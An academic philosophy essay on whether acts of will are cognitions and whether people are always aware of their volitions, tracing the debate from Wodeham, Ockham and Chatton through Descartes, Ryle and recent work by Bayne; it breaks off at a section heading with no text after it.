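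Pickavé mentions a related oddity that Gregory found in the theory. If emotions are cognitions, then people acquire cognitions by getting angry, which is not how most of us think of anger. Wodeham could answer that a man angered by an insult acquires a different sort of cognition from the one that made him angry, because his anger presents the insult in a different way. But as Pickavé observes, if the new cognition is so unlike the old one, it is again unclear why we should call it a cognition, especially if the anger can get its object from the thought that provoked it.

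The walker cannot tell from her earlier thoughts which path she has chosen, as the case of choosing against one's judgement showed. If her decision also presents the left-hand path to her, she might be able to tell from that, provided she can distinguish it from merely thinking about the path again. Gregory could reply that she learns which path she has chosen when her intellect turns to the decision and grasps what it is a decision to do. That may be so, but this is a further cognition, and he would then have to count it.

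It is unclear which of Wodeham's premises Gregory meant to reject. If the will adds only a feeling, he might say that the feeling is not an experience of the path, so a vital act need not be an experience of its object. Or he might say that it is an experience of the path but not a cognition of it, which is closer to what John of Ripa later held. He would probably have preferred the first reply, since he thought that the intellect supplies everything cognitive. On that reply, the walker who has lost all her thoughts would have a feeling directed at the path without being aware of the path. Gregory's complaint about superfluous cognitions does not settle whether she would be aware of the feeling.

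### FitzRalph: awareness of the act without its object

FitzRalph held that a volition about a thing is not a cognition of that thing. He added that the volition is "perhaps" a cognition of itself, because it is present to the intellect, and cited Augustine's remarks on the mind's presence to itself in support. Kitanov (2017), in *Richard FitzRalph on Whether Cognition and Volition are Really the Same*, accordingly treats the question as an Augustinian puzzle.

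FitzRalph's view resembles the intellect-only account, since on both views the walker learns about the left-hand path from her intellect and not from her will. But on the intellect-only account a volition is not a cognition at all, whereas FitzRalph allows that it may be a cognition, though only of itself. He can grant Wodeham that volitions are vital acts and that experiences are cognitions, but he must deny that a vital act is always an experience of its *object*.

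His position implies that the walker in the thought experiment may still be aware that she is willing after God has removed her thoughts, because her decision remains present to her intellect. But she does not know what she is willing, because she has no cognition of going left and her decision does not supply one.

An everyday case gives FitzRalph weak support. A man opens the fridge with a definite sense of wanting something but cannot say what. It seems to him that he is aware of an appetite without being aware of its object. But he may not yet want anything in particular, and a vague appetite is not a decision. It is much harder to imagine someone who is aware of having just decided but has no idea what she decided to do.

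FitzRalph's view is also awkward in cases without a miracle. The walker is aware of two possible paths through her intellect, and she knows through her volition that she has willed, but she still has to connect her willing to one of the paths. Wodeham needs no separate connection, because on his view the act of willing is also the cognition of what she wills.

The appeal to presence also needs some restriction. Augustine was speaking of the mind, which is never absent from itself, and his argument does not automatically extend to each of the mind's acts. Dispositions are present in the soul too, and Aquinas had already granted that having one is not enough for knowing of it. FitzRalph would have to say that only an *act* can be a cognition of itself by being present. That is plausible, but then presence alone does not explain the awareness. Something about being an act must explain it, and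 Wodeham's question about what distinguishes a vital act from a disposition remains unanswered.

### Ripa: perceiving without cognizing

John of Ripa, active in the 1350s, accepted more of Wodeham's argument than the other critics did. He agreed that a volition is a vital act and that the soul experiences an object through every such act. He said that to be glad or sad about something is to perceive it, and that the same is true of other acts and passions of the will. But he denied that every experience is a cognition. He called a volition a *perception* of its object and held that only some perceptions are cognitions.

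In the thought experiment, then, Ripa's walker would perceive going left by willing it, though she would not cognize it. It is hard to say what this would be like, because any example from ordinary life also includes cognitions. Someone who is happy about a letter, for instance, has also read it. Ripa would say that her happiness is itself a way of perceiving the news, different from reading it, and that this perception would remain even if everything else were removed.

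One of Ripa's reasons for refusing to call this a cognition is that every cognition is a likeness or image of its object. The walker's thought of the wood is in some sense a likeness of the wood, but no act of will, as such, is a likeness of anything. Wodeham would hardly accept this premise as neutral. His own test for a cognition was whether something appears to the person, and Ripa has admitted that the soul experiences an object by willing it. Their disagreement depends on whether a thing can be experienced without appearing in the picture-like way that a seen or imagined thing does.

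Ripa's other argument is a regress that does not rely on images. If the walker's decision to go left is a cognition of going left, it must add some further way of perceiving, because merely thinking about going left is also a cognition. If the addition were purely cognitive, willing would be just more thinking. If it were partly cognitive and partly something else, the same question would arise about the something else, and so on without end. The regress stops only if the will adds a way of perceiving that is not cognitive at all. But that way of perceiving is what makes the decision a volition, so being a volition does not make it a cognition.

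The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that whatever distinguishes willing from thinking must be something added to cognition. Kinds do not always differ in this way. Red and blue are both colours, but red is not colour with something other than colour added to it. Wodeham could say that willing and thinking are likewise two kinds of cognition, each wholly cognitive, that differ in how they present their objects.

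Whether willing counts as cognition matters for self-knowledge, even if Wodeham's answering like this may make him and Ripa seem to disagree only about a word. Both think that the soul experiences its object in willing, and that it does so differently than in thinking. If willing is a kind of cognition, the walker's decision is already the kind of mental act from which judgements arise, and she may be able to form a judgement based on it. If the will instead has its own way of perceiving, somebody has to explain how what she perceives by willing can become something she knows.

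According to Lavender (2024), in *John of Ripa on Experience and Reflexivity*, Ripa followed Aquinas in holding that a person is aware of an object when she has a representation of it and is related to that representation in a special way. Ripa tried to explain why this relation also gives her an experience of her own awareness. His theory would explain well how the walker knows that she is *thinking* about the wood. It is less clear that it explains how she knows that she has decided, because Ripa denied that a volition is a likeness of its object. In the thought experiment, she might perceive going left and still not notice that she was willing it.

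### Whether the dispute was about emotion

Historians disagree about what question these writers were answering. Most recent scholars think the dispute was about emotion. Medieval writers used "volition" for love, hatred and joy as well as for decisions, and Wodeham presents his argument in a discussion of *enjoyment*, the love of God for his own sake. Perler compares his position with modern cognitivist theories of emotion, such as Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgements of value. Perler thinks Wodeham's apprehensions fall short of judgements but are still evaluative, in that to love something is to apprehend it as good or pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Simo Knuuttila, likewise describes Wodeham's volitions as evaluative cognitions and notes a resemblance to the Stoics, though apparently not a historical connection.

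Pickavé also regards Wodeham as a cognitivist about emotions, but emphasises a different motive. Love is always love of someone or something, and on Pickavé's reading, Wodeham believed that his opponents could not account for this. If an emotion were only an act of appetite, it would have no object, so Wodeham made it a cognition to give it one.

Lavender (2023), in *The mark of the mental in the fourteenth century*, proposes that the dispute was about what distinguishes occurrent mental states from everything else. Philosophers call such a feature a "mark of the mental". The best-known candidate is direction towards an object, which the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano said he had found in the scholastics. In Lavender's view, Wodeham, FitzRalph and Ripa each offered a different mark. Wodeham's is that an object appears to the person who is in the state. Ripa's is broader, since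 he requires only that she perceive an object, whether or not she cognizes it. FitzRalph's is less clear, because his remark about volitions is brief, but he may have thought that a mental act is one that its owner can know simply because it is present to her. The proposal fits the larger claim Lavender (2022) defends in *The Subjective Turn*, that fourteenth-century debates about cognition were debates about conscious experience.

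Wodeham allowed that a volition can be a bare apprehension. His remarks about assent would therefore be puzzling if the question had been whether emotions are evaluations, as one interpretation holds. Perler thinks that even this apprehension is evaluative, but the passage he relies on does not show this. Wodeham says there that people can love a pleasant thing when they have only a simple cognition of it, which does not imply that they cognize it *as* pleasant.

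There would have been little to argue about over whether emotions have objects, since many who denied that volitions are cognitions agreed that volitions have objects. Wodeham seems to have known this. He said that on the common view we would love without perceiving the object, which takes for granted that our love would have one. Even his stone has a place toward which it falls. Neither case includes any awareness of the object, and we would expect Wodeham to criticize this lack if Lavender is right.

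The setting of the argument supports the emotional reading, and a theory of mental acts in general can also be a theory of emotions. But the two readings lead to different conclusions about the walker. Her decision to go left is not an emotion, and she may feel nothing in particular when she makes it. Wodeham's argument applies to her if it depends only on her decision's being a mental act, but it may not if it depends on how emotions such as love or anger feel.

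The readings also differ over how she might recognise her choice. Apprehending the left-hand path as good would not be enough, because she already did so while making up her mind, and the view from the hill may still look good to her after she has decided against it. Wodeham therefore has to say that a chosen path appears to her differently from a merely attractive one.

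## Whether awareness of willing takes a second mental act: Ockham, Chatton and Durand

If Wodeham is right, the walker's decision makes her aware of the left-hand path, but this does not explain how she is aware of the decision itself. If that awareness belongs to her intellect, her intellect may need a new act that is about the decision, or the decision's presence in her soul may be enough. William of Ockham thought she needs a new act. Walter Chatton and the French Dominican Durand of St.-Pourçain (d. 1334) held that people can be aware of a mental act without a second one, though they explained this in different ways.

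### Ockham's inner perception

Ockham took it as obvious that everyone experiences in himself that he thinks, loves, rejoices and grieves. He explained this by *intuitive cognition*, a kind of awareness by which a person can know whether a thing exists here and now. A woman who sees Socrates in front of her judges at once that he exists and is pale. After he leaves, she can still think about him and his pallor, but she can't tell from that thought whether he is still pale, or even alive. Ockham called this kind of thought *abstractive*, and it includes memory and imagination. Brower-Toland (2012), in *Medieval Approaches to Consciousness*, compares intuitive cognition to perception, because it both produces judgements about what is present and justifies them without inference.

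Ockham argued that a person's intellect must have intuitive cognitions of her own mental acts, since nothing else could explain how she knows that she is thinking. She does not learn it through her senses, because no one can see or hear thoughts, volitions, delight or sadness. She does not infer it either, because "I am thinking" is a contingent truth, and Ockham held that it does not follow necessarily from any other contingent truth. It does follow from "I am thinking about lunch", but anyone who knows that already knows that she is thinking. An abstractive cognition would not help, because it does not show whether its object exists now.

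The same argument applies to willing. When the walker decides to go left, her decision causes an intuitive cognition of itself in her intellect, and this causes the judgement that she has decided. Ockham insisted that the direct act and the reflex act are two acts, and that strictly speaking no act turns back on itself. His account is therefore a higher-order one that treats awareness of one's own mind as a kind of perception. David Armstrong and William Lycan have more recently defended similar views, while David Rosenthal holds that the second act is a thought that one is in the mental state in question.

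Ockham's argument has a gap because he denied that people have an intuitive cognition of their own souls. Brower-Toland (2014) points out in *William Ockham on the Scope and Limits of Consciousness* that a person who perceives a mental act therefore seems entitled to judge that the act exists, but not that it exists *in her*. The walker could infer that the decision is hers because she never perceives anyone else's, but Ockham wanted to explain self-knowledge without inference.

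### Loving without knowing it

Ockham held that awareness of an act is a second act, so the first act can occur without it. He said that a man whose only cognition is of an external object is not aware of thinking about that object, and that if asked at that moment whether he is aware of it, he ought not to agree that he is.

Ockham likewise said that someone who loves a thing need not perceive that he loves it. A father absorbed in watching his daughter play loves her at that moment, but he may have no thought about his love. On Ockham's account, if he were aware of his love, he would have a second act directed at it, and the love itself would be no different.

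This is compatible with Ockham's remark that everyone experiences his own loving and grieving, since he did not say that people experience every such act. He once wrote, less carefully, that every act of the intellect is evidently known to itself, but his considered view is that a person who thinks of something *can* know that she is thinking of it. Aquinas's argument about volitions seemed to need a similar restriction.

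### Chatton's alternative

Chatton thought Ockham put too much distance between a person and her own acts. If she knows what she is thinking by perceiving her thought, an angel who perceived the same thought would know it just as well, and she would not need to communicate it to him. If the perception does not reveal what the thought is about, she is certain only that she is thinking, but people are just as certain of what they are thinking about. Ockham could answer that no other human being can perceive her thoughts, but she would then know them better than other people do only because they lack the access an angel might have.

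Chatton also imagined a case in which God causes someone to perceive an act of thinking about a stone when no such act exists. Either she will believe that she is thinking about a stone, and be wrong about what she is most certain of, or the perception is not enough to give her self-knowledge. Ockham could have answered this, since he held that an intuitive cognition of something non-existent leads a person to judge that it does *not* exist. As Brower-Toland observes, this is an odd way to defend the security of self-knowledge, because the person would know that she was not in a certain state because she seemed to be in it.

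Chatton holds that the mind experiences things in two ways. It experiences a stone as an object, but its own act "as a living subject experiences its own act". For this second kind of experience, the mind only has to receive the act and needs no cognition of it. He says that if we took away every cognition a person might have of her love and left only the love, she would still experience herself as loving. Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan of the previous generation, had similarly written that the soul senses with complete certainty, in a manner rather like touch, that it thinks and wills. Brower-Toland, in *Olivi on Consciousness and Self-Knowledge*, reads Olivi too as a same-order theorist.

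Chatton distinguishes this experience from *knowing* that one loves. To know it, a person must also form the proposition "I love this". Once she has both, the love can cause her to assent to the proposition without her first perceiving the love.

This account suits volitions particularly well. Chatton believed that loving and willing do not represent anything, so the walker's decision cannot make her aware of it by representing itself. She can still be aware of it because her mind has received it. Her decision therefore need not be a cognition, whether of the path, as Wodeham held, or of itself, as FitzRalph tentatively suggested.

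The account's weakness is that it explains little. Like FitzRalph's appeal to presence, it leaves open why receiving an act should produce an experience when receiving a disposition does not. Wodeham, who agreed with Ockham about reflex acts, held that we experience an act only by perceiving it.

### Whether a second act requires a third

Chatton's best-known objection to Ockham is that one reflex act would lead to infinitely many. On Ockham's general theory, an object that is present and close enough causes an intuitive cognition of itself. So if the walker's decision causes a perception of it, that perception should cause another, and so on. Chatton challenged Ockham to say why the series should stop at the second act, since that act is in the intellect just as the thought of a stone is.

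In his later *Quodlibets*, a collection of disputed questions, Ockham replied that the human intellect can have only so many perceptions at once, and that the first acts hinder it from perceiving later ones. God could extend the series for ever, but without his intervention it stops somewhere. Ockham said he did not know where, though he suspected that people ordinarily cannot perceive the second act. He reported that he experienced his seeing of a stone but not his perception of that seeing. He also cited Augustine, who had often read something without knowing what he had read, because his mind was on something else.

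This reply stops the series, since Ockham now says that an act causes a perception of itself only if nothing impedes it. It also helps explain why people fail to perceive some of their first-order acts. A man looking intently at something may hear a noise without perceiving that he hears it.

Another version of Chatton's objection does not depend on how much the intellect can hold. Suppose the walker perceives her decision but is not conscious of perceiving it. Chatton thought the decision would then be present to her only as an object, much as the signpost is, and not as something she was doing. To experience the decision as her own, she would have to be conscious of perceiving it, which on Ockham's theory requires a third act.

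Ockham can reject the claim that a perception makes a person aware of something only if she is conscious of that perception. The walker who sees the signpost is aware of it even if she never thinks about her seeing, so the infinite regress does not follow. But this answer does not explain how she recognises the decision as hers, and Ockham's denial that she perceives her own soul makes that harder to explain. I think this is Chatton's better point, and it holds even if there is no regress.

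### Durand: one act with two objects

Durand approached the matter through a general claim, which he defended in about 1312, that a mental power can have only one act at a time. Hartman, in *Durand of St.-Pourçain on Reflex Acts and State Consciousness*, calls this the *one-act-at-a-time thesis*. On this view, the intellect can think about several things at once, but only in a single act.

Durand's main argument starts from Aristotle's example of judging that white differs from sweet. If one person sees something white and another tastes something sweet, neither can compare the two, so the judgment requires a single person. It also requires a single power that grasps both qualities, because sight does not grasp sweetness and taste does not grasp whiteness. Durand argued that it requires a single act as well. Separate acts of thinking about white and thinking about sweet would not include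 the difference between the two qualities, even taken together. A third act that grasped the difference would have to grasp white and sweet too, because nobody can grasp a difference without grasping the things that differ, and the first two acts would then be superfluous.

Thomas Wylton, who replied to Durand almost at once, said that the two simpler acts must remain, because otherwise the person would not know whether her comparison was true. Hartman finds an answer in another of Durand's works. The single act *virtually* contains the simpler ones, which means that it has at least the content they would have had, without their being present as separate acts. Durand compared the single act to softness, a single quality that shares something with both wetness and dryness. A soft thing is easy to mould, like a wet one, and holds its shape, like a dry one. If the single act has all the content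 needed for the comparison, it is hard to see what Wylton's additional acts would contribute.

Durand then applied the argument to reflex acts. A woman who thinks that she is thinking about a rose is relating two things, the rose and her thought. A thought about the rose and a separate thought about that thought would not relate them, any more than separate thoughts of white and sweet amount to a comparison. She must have one act that includes the rose, the act of thinking, and the relation between them. The rose is its primary object and the act itself is its secondary object. Franz Brentano later said much the same about hearing. He thought its primary object is a sound and its secondary object is the hearing itself. Durand's account is a same-order account like Chatton's, but Durand held that the act is about itself, which Chatton denied.

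The argument may not work for decisions, because Durand limits each *power* to one act at a time. If the will and the intellect are distinct powers, as Aquinas held, the walker can have a decision in her will and a cognition of it in her intellect at the same moment without violating the thesis. The argument about comparisons implies that her judgement "I have chosen the left-hand path" is a single act covering the path, the choice and the relation between them, but that judgement is an act of her intellect, and the choice is a separate act. Applied to volitions, then, Durand's reasoning seems to lead to two acts, the same number that Ockham posited.

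Thinking about a rose makes it true that one is thinking about it, but the walker can think about the left-hand path without having chosen it. So even if an act of thinking can include awareness of itself, something more has to connect her thought of the path with her act of will.

### Whether every mental act would be conscious

Same-order accounts face the opposite objection from the regress, that a person who needs no second act to be aware of her mental acts should be aware of all of them. Guy Terrena, a contemporary of Durand's, pointed out that he could think that he was alive without thinking that he was thinking it. He argued that if the direct act and the reflex act were really the same, one could not exist without the other. Peter of Palude, who otherwise followed Durand closely, also thought it contrary to experience that the two always occur together.

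Wodeham used an example from Augustine against Chatton. People walking across a bridge often do not notice that they see it, but they must see it, or they would grope about as if in the dark.

This example creates a difficulty for Wodeham's own argument about volitions. The premise that seemed most likely to fill the gap in that argument was that nobody experiences anything without being aware of the experience, but he denies this in the case of the bridge.

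Chatton accepted that people experience all their acts and denied only that they attend to all of them. The man on the bridge experiences his seeing, but he doesn't form the proposition "I am seeing a bridge", so he doesn't know that he sees. If he later attends to a trace the seeing left in his memory, he can realise that he saw the bridge.

Durand similarly held that every act of the intellect, or at least every "perfect" one, is known to the person who has it, though she does not always *discern* it. His evidence was that people can later remember acts they did not notice at the time. In Hartman's illustration, someone is too absorbed in a glass of wine to notice that she is thinking about it, but if you ask her what she was just doing, she can tell you. Durand held that people can remember only what they have already cognized, so she must have cognized her thinking at the time. This evidence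 is weaker than he supposed, because she may remember only the wine and infer that she was thinking about it.

Hartman suggests that Durand could answer Guy by treating the direct act as part of a larger whole. When a woman discerns that she is thinking about a rose, her act includes everything in a simple thought about the rose, and more. She can also have the simple thought without the rest. So the fact that the larger act is not two separate acts does not imply that everyone who thinks about a rose discerns that they are doing so. Durand did not explain why people discern some acts and not others.

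This brings the two sides closer than they first appear. Ockham, Chatton and Durand all allow that the man on the bridge may fail to notice his seeing. Ockham says he is then not aware of it at all, while the other two say he is aware of it without attending to it. The man would have difficulty finding out who is right by examining himself, because once he checked whether he was aware of his seeing, he would be attending to it.

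### Aquinas on one act or two

Medieval writers on both sides might have appealed to Aquinas, who seems to have taken both positions. In his early commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theological textbook, he wrote that I understand something and understand that I understand it by the same operation. But in question 87 of the *Summa Theologiae*, he counted understanding a stone and understanding that one understands it as two acts.

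Palude, who thought that Aquinas agreed with Durand, took the later passage to be about *remembering* an earlier thought. This reading is hard to believe, because Aquinas refers there to understanding that one understands the stone, not that one understood it. Hartman reports that Therese Cory also interprets Aquinas as a same-order theorist. On another interpretation, Aquinas's view resembled that of the English Carmelite John Baconthorpe, who thought that a person reflecting on her thinking has only the reflex act. For Baconthorpe, this act represents the direct act, which need not still exist, just as a thought might represent an absent rose.

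Perhaps the simplest way to reconcile the passages is that Aquinas was describing two kinds of awareness. A person thinking about a stone is aware of her thinking in that very act, but thinking about her thinking takes another act. Brower-Toland (2024), in *Activity and Subjectivity*, attributes the first kind to Aquinas, saying that for him the mind is immediately acquainted with itself as the subject of its acts. He may also have changed his mind, since he wrote the *Summa* more than a decade after he began the commentary.

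Neither passage is about volitions. Even if a single operation can be both a person's understanding of a stone and her understanding that she understands it, a single operation cannot be both her willing and her understanding that she wills unless willing is a kind of understanding, which Aquinas denied. On his principles, then, the walker's *understanding* that she has decided must be distinct from her decision. She might still have a more basic acquaintance with the decision, because Aquinas says that people perceive themselves exercising vital activities in general, not only thinking.

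### Wanting to know an act one has not noticed

Ockham answered the regress differently before he appealed to the intellect's limited capacity. In a disputed question from about 1318, he argued that a mental act is not enough to cause a perception of itself, and that the person must also *will* to know the act. He thought experience supports this, since people often see without perceiving that they see. The series can stop because someone can will to know one of her acts without willing to know the next.

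But Ockham also held that nobody can love or will a thing she does not already know. To become aware of her decision, the walker must want to know it, but to want to know it, she must already be aware of it. In *William of Ockham and Adam of Wodeham on the Role of the Will* (2023), Gamboa calls this the *loop problem* and thinks Olivi may have noticed it before Ockham wrote. In *The Role of the Will in Chatton's and Ockham's Theories of Consciousness* (2022), Gamboa argues that Chatton faced it too. Both men held that a person must apprehend an external thing before she can want it, but they reversed this order for mental acts.

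The requirement is especially awkward for volitions, because wanting to know a volition is itself a volition. The walker would become aware of one act of will by means of another, so whenever she noticed a decision, she would probably miss the other act of will. This does not lead to an infinite series.

Brower-Toland finds a possible solution in Ockham's discussion of love. Ockham says that if a person loves something, has a cognition of what he loves, and wants to know his own act, he becomes aware of his love at once. This desire to know one's own act might be general. Someone can want to attend to whatever she is feeling or seeing without having any particular feeling or sight in mind, just as she can decide to think about yesterday before remembering anything that happened. She would need only the general concept of feeling or seeing.

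This answer works rather well for the walker. When she stops at the fork, she presumably wants to know which way she will go before she has made any decision, so the want does not depend on her being aware of the decision. The answer works less well for Ockham's other examples. People who grieve usually notice their grief without having wanted to attend to their feelings. Brower-Toland objects that a general want also can't explain why we notice one thing and not another. A driver who wants to attend to what she hears may be conscious of hearing the news on the radio but not of hearing her children singing in the back seat.

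It is also unclear where the walker got her general concept of a decision. If she first acquired it by noticing one of her own decisions, she could not have used it to notice that decision. She might have learned it from how other people talk and behave, but Ockham would then have to explain how she came to apply it to something in herself that she had never perceived.

Ockham's later answer to the regress avoids the loop, at least on Brower-Toland's reading. If a decision causes a perception of itself whenever nothing gets in the way, the walker does not have to want anything first. Gamboa denies that Ockham gave up the requirement of a prior act of will, and concludes that he had no clear solution. Wodeham kept the requirement, saying that he perceived his own seeing only when he chose to, so he faces the same problem. The passage in the *Quodlibets* favours Brower-Toland, since Ockham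 explains the limits of awareness there without mentioning the will. But he does not retract his earlier view, and even on Brower-Toland's reading he still seems to think that people can turn their attention to acts they had not noticed. He needs to explain how they can choose to attend to something they are unaware of.

John Duns Scotus had a better explanation of how people direct their thoughts. He compared the intellect to the eye, which sees one point distinctly and many others around it indistinctly. If the walker is already dimly aware of her decision, she can choose to attend to it without choosing something unknown to her. Durand could say much the same, because he held that people cognize even the acts they do not discern. Chatton could say that the walker experiences her decision before she attends to it, but he held that this experience involves no cognition of the act. He would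 therefore have to add that a person can want to know an act merely because she experiences it. This addition seems reasonable, since the point of the rule is that nobody can want something she is completely unaware of.

Ockham could adopt this solution only if he conceded that the father who was absorbed in watching his daughter was dimly aware of loving her all along.

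## Whether there can be acts of will of which the agent is unaware

Ockham thought that a father absorbed in watching his daughter could love her without being aware of his love. If decisions can be like that, the walker at the fork might decide to go left without knowing that she had decided anything. René Descartes, writing three centuries later, held that this could never happen.

### Descartes on willing and perceiving

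In *The Passions of the Soul*, first published in 1649, Descartes (2010) divided the soul's thoughts into actions and passions. Volitions are actions, because people experience them as coming directly from the soul. Perceptions are passions in a broad sense, because the soul often receives them from the things they represent. "We can't will anything without thereby perceiving that we are willing it," he wrote, and he thought this was certain. He held that the soul is active in willing and passive in perceiving that it wills, but added that the perception is really the same thing as the volition.

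This looks like a contradiction, since Descartes had just separated volitions from perceptions. His answer is in the book's opening article, which says that philosophers call an event a passion with regard to the thing it happens to and an action with regard to whatever brings it about, though it is a single event. When a barber shaves a customer, the barber does the shaving and the customer undergoes it. A barber who shaves himself does both. The walker's decision is similar, because her soul both produces the decision and undergoes the awareness of it. Descartes thought that people call it an action only because that name sounds better.

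Descartes gives a same-order account, on which willing and being aware of willing are one event, so no regress can start. This suits volitions better than Durand's account, on which the walker has two acts.

The identity would explain why nobody wills without knowing it, but it does not prove that this never happens. Descartes had been more cautious about the identity eight years earlier. In a letter of 28 January 1641, included in his *Correspondence*, he told his friend Marin Mersenne that nobody can will anything without knowing it, and that this knowledge requires an idea. He said only that he did not *insist* that the idea was different from the act. So he was already sure that people always know their volitions, but not yet sure how they know them.

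He based this on a very general claim, made a month earlier in another letter to Mersenne, that nothing can be in his mind without his being aware of it. He said this follows because the soul is distinct from the body and its essence is to think. But it follows only if all thinking includes awareness of itself, which Ockham would have denied.

Descartes also had a reply to apparent counterexamples. If a friend suddenly thrusts a hand towards our eyes in fun, we blink, even though we know he will not hurt us and we would rather keep our eyes open. Descartes attributed the blink to the machinery of the body. He thought that people often breathe, eat and walk in the same way, without any contribution from the will, so a walker's separate steps may involve no volitions. This is reasonable for blinking. But if every movement made unawares counts as merely bodily for that reason, no movement could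 be evidence of an unnoticed volition, so Descartes needed a mark of willing that did not already include awareness.

Descartes claimed that volitions are *self-intimating*, meaning that they cannot occur without their owner being aware of them. This differs from the claim that people are never wrong when they think they have willed something, and someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A hypochondriac, for example, might notice every illness he has and also several that he does not have. Descartes also thought that people cannot be mistaken in feeling a passion such as sadness, even in a dream.

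### Awareness by definition

Locke defined volition as an act that the agent performs "knowingly". In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume defined the will as nothing but "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly start a new movement of the body or a new perception of the mind. A volition is then the feeling that accompanies such an act, rather than the act itself. An unfelt feeling is hard to make sense of, so on Hume's definition there are no unconscious volitions.

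However, a definition cannot settle the matter. Suppose that the walker is worrying about an unpaid bill when she reaches the fork, and that something in her settles on the left-hand path without her noticing. Locke and Hume would refuse to call this event a volition, but it would still have done what volitions do, since it would have determined which way she went and set her legs moving. We could still ask whether such unnoticed events can occur, whatever we call them.

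In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, an early eighteenth-century dialogue replying to Locke, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (2005) defined a volition as an effort towards what one finds good and away from what one finds bad, arising from one's awareness of those things. He thought that other efforts arise from perceptions that people do not notice. He preferred to call these efforts *appetitions*, because people customarily apply "volition" only to actions that one can be aware of and reflect on.

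Leibniz's reason concerns the use of a word, so it does not imply that an appetition works differently from a volition. He also required only that a person *can* be aware of a volition, which is weaker than Descartes's claim and allows for a volition that she could have noticed but did not.

Leibniz discussed the walker who turns left or right at the end of a lane, seemingly without a preference. He thought that nobody is ever perfectly balanced between two options, because countless faint stimuli from the surroundings and from inside the body make one direction slightly more comfortable than the other. The walker overlooks the grounds of her choice but may be well aware of the choice itself. Leibniz also said elsewhere in the dialogue that people do not always notice their reason for deciding as they do. So his example should not count as an unconscious decision.

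### Ryle's challenge

Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind*, which came out in 1949, turned the self-intimation of volitions into an argument against their existence. He pointed out that nobody reports having performed five quick volitions and two slow ones before lunch. He asked how many acts of will a person performs in reciting a nursery rhyme backwards, and whether such acts are strong or weak, pleasant or unpleasant, or possible to interrupt. People who have no trouble describing their headaches and daydreams have nothing to say in reply. His argument runs roughly as follows:

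- If people performed volitions, they would be aware of them.
- If people were aware of their volitions, they could count and describe them.
- Nobody can count or describe volitions.
- Therefore, people do not perform volitions.

Someone who believes in volitions can reject the claim that we can count whatever acts we are aware of. A walker is aware of walking but cannot say how many steps she has taken. If she has been thinking all morning, it would be absurd to ask how many thoughts she has had. We can count events only if we have a rule for where one ends and the next begins, and a person may be aware of an activity without having such a rule.

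Ryle's target was also a specific theory, that every voluntary movement has an act of will behind it. On that theory, reciting a rhyme would involve a great many acts of will. People do count and describe their *decisions*. The walker can report that she made two that morning, one to leave the car at home and one to go left, and that leaving the car was the harder. Ryle accepted that people choose and make up their minds. He objected only that most voluntary actions do not follow any indecision, so these choices cannot be the acts of will that the theory requires. His argument is therefore a good one against a volition for every syllable, but it does not apply to the walker's decision at the fork.

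Someone who holds that a speaker performs a volition for every syllable could instead give up self-intimation and say that people perform many volitions without being aware of them. This answers Ryle, but it also gives up the main reason anyone had for believing in such volitions, which was that people find them in themselves. Belief in them would then need other evidence.

### What choosers notice

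Psychologists had been asking people to describe acts of will some forty years before Ryle wrote. In work he published in 1910, Narziss Ach had people read pairs of nonsense syllables repeatedly, until one member of a pair automatically brought the other to mind. Then he showed them a syllable and told them to do something different with it, such as find a rhyme, so that they had to act against the habit. Afterwards they described tension in the body, a thought of the goal, a feeling of effort, and an experience that Ach considered the core of the act and expressed as "I really will". They noticed much less when the habit was weak or the task had become familiar.

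At about the same time, Albert Michotte and his co-worker Prüm, at Louvain in Belgium, studied choices that involved no struggle. They showed people two numbers and asked them to choose, for a serious reason, which of two arithmetical operations to perform on the numbers. The participants signalled when they had chosen, then described the choosing without doing the calculation. Many reported what Michotte and Prüm called a "consciousness of action", a sense that they themselves were doing something rather than watching one option win.

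These reports go against Ryle's claim that nobody can describe a volition. But they came from small numbers of trained observers, some of whom probably knew what their colleagues hoped to find. When the American psychologist Raymond Wheeler ran similar experiments a decade later, his observers analysed the experience of choosing into muscular and other bodily sensations and found no separate element of will. So people may agree that they noticed something when they chose but disagree about what it was. And since Ach's participants noticed most when willing was difficult, the results don't show whether people notice anything when they choose easily.

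### Bayne's argument against unconscious volition

In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) defends Descartes's conclusion without relying on Descartes's theory of the soul. Bayne takes a volition to be a passing mental representation that starts and guides behaviour. A volition is conscious if there is something it is like to have it, even if it is not the centre of attention. Someone who picks up a glass attends mostly to the glass, but Bayne thinks she also has a faint experience of her own agency.

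He begins with *anarchic hand syndrome*, a disorder that looks like a counterexample. After damage to the front of the brain and to the fibres that join its two halves, one of the patient's hands moves purposefully against the patient's wishes. It may grasp a doorknob, or lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink. In one case it took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving. Patients hold the hand back with the other one and complain that it "has a mind of its own". Something in the patient must represent the goal of these movements, yet patients seem to learn about them as they would learn about somebody else's.

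Bayne agrees that these representations are unconscious but denies that they are volitions. The sight of the cup triggers the movement, whatever the patient believes or intends. He contrasts this with a man who has resolved to avoid sugar and finds himself reaching for a doughnut at an office party. The man will keep his hands in his pockets if he learns that the doughnut is poisonous, or if someone offers him a million dollars to resist. As far as Bayne knows, neither the warning nor the offer would have any effect on an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to do something like sit on it to stop it.

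He concludes that a volition has to be the agent's own, which means that it must fit in with her beliefs, intentions and commitments. From this he develops an argument with three premises:

- A volition belongs to the person as a whole, and not just to some mechanism inside her.
- Whatever belongs to the person as a whole must be able to contribute to *central coordinating agency*, the activity in which she brings her beliefs, desires and intentions to bear on one another.
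- Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

Bayne argues that if all three premises are true, unconscious volitions are impossible. He supports the last premise with a comparison to perception. What people perceive unconsciously can speed up or slow down their thinking, but they cannot reason about it or plan around it until they become conscious of it.

The argument's weak point is the word "able". Suppose the distracted walker has settled on the left-hand path without being conscious of it, but would become conscious of it as soon as a companion asked where she was going. Her volition is able to contribute to her reasoning because it is able to become conscious. The premises then imply that a volition must be *capable* of being conscious, as Leibniz thought, not that it always is conscious. Bayne does say that the contribution must be direct, which would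 rule out the walker's case. But someone who believes in unconscious volitions will ask why a representation has to be ready for immediate use to be the agent's own.

The anarchic hand does not decide the issue either. The patient is unaware of the representation, but the representation is also unconnected to anything she believes or wants, so the case cannot show which of these facts prevents it from being a volition. A better test would be an action that fits the agent's beliefs and intentions although she is unaware of willing it.

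### The case for unconscious volition

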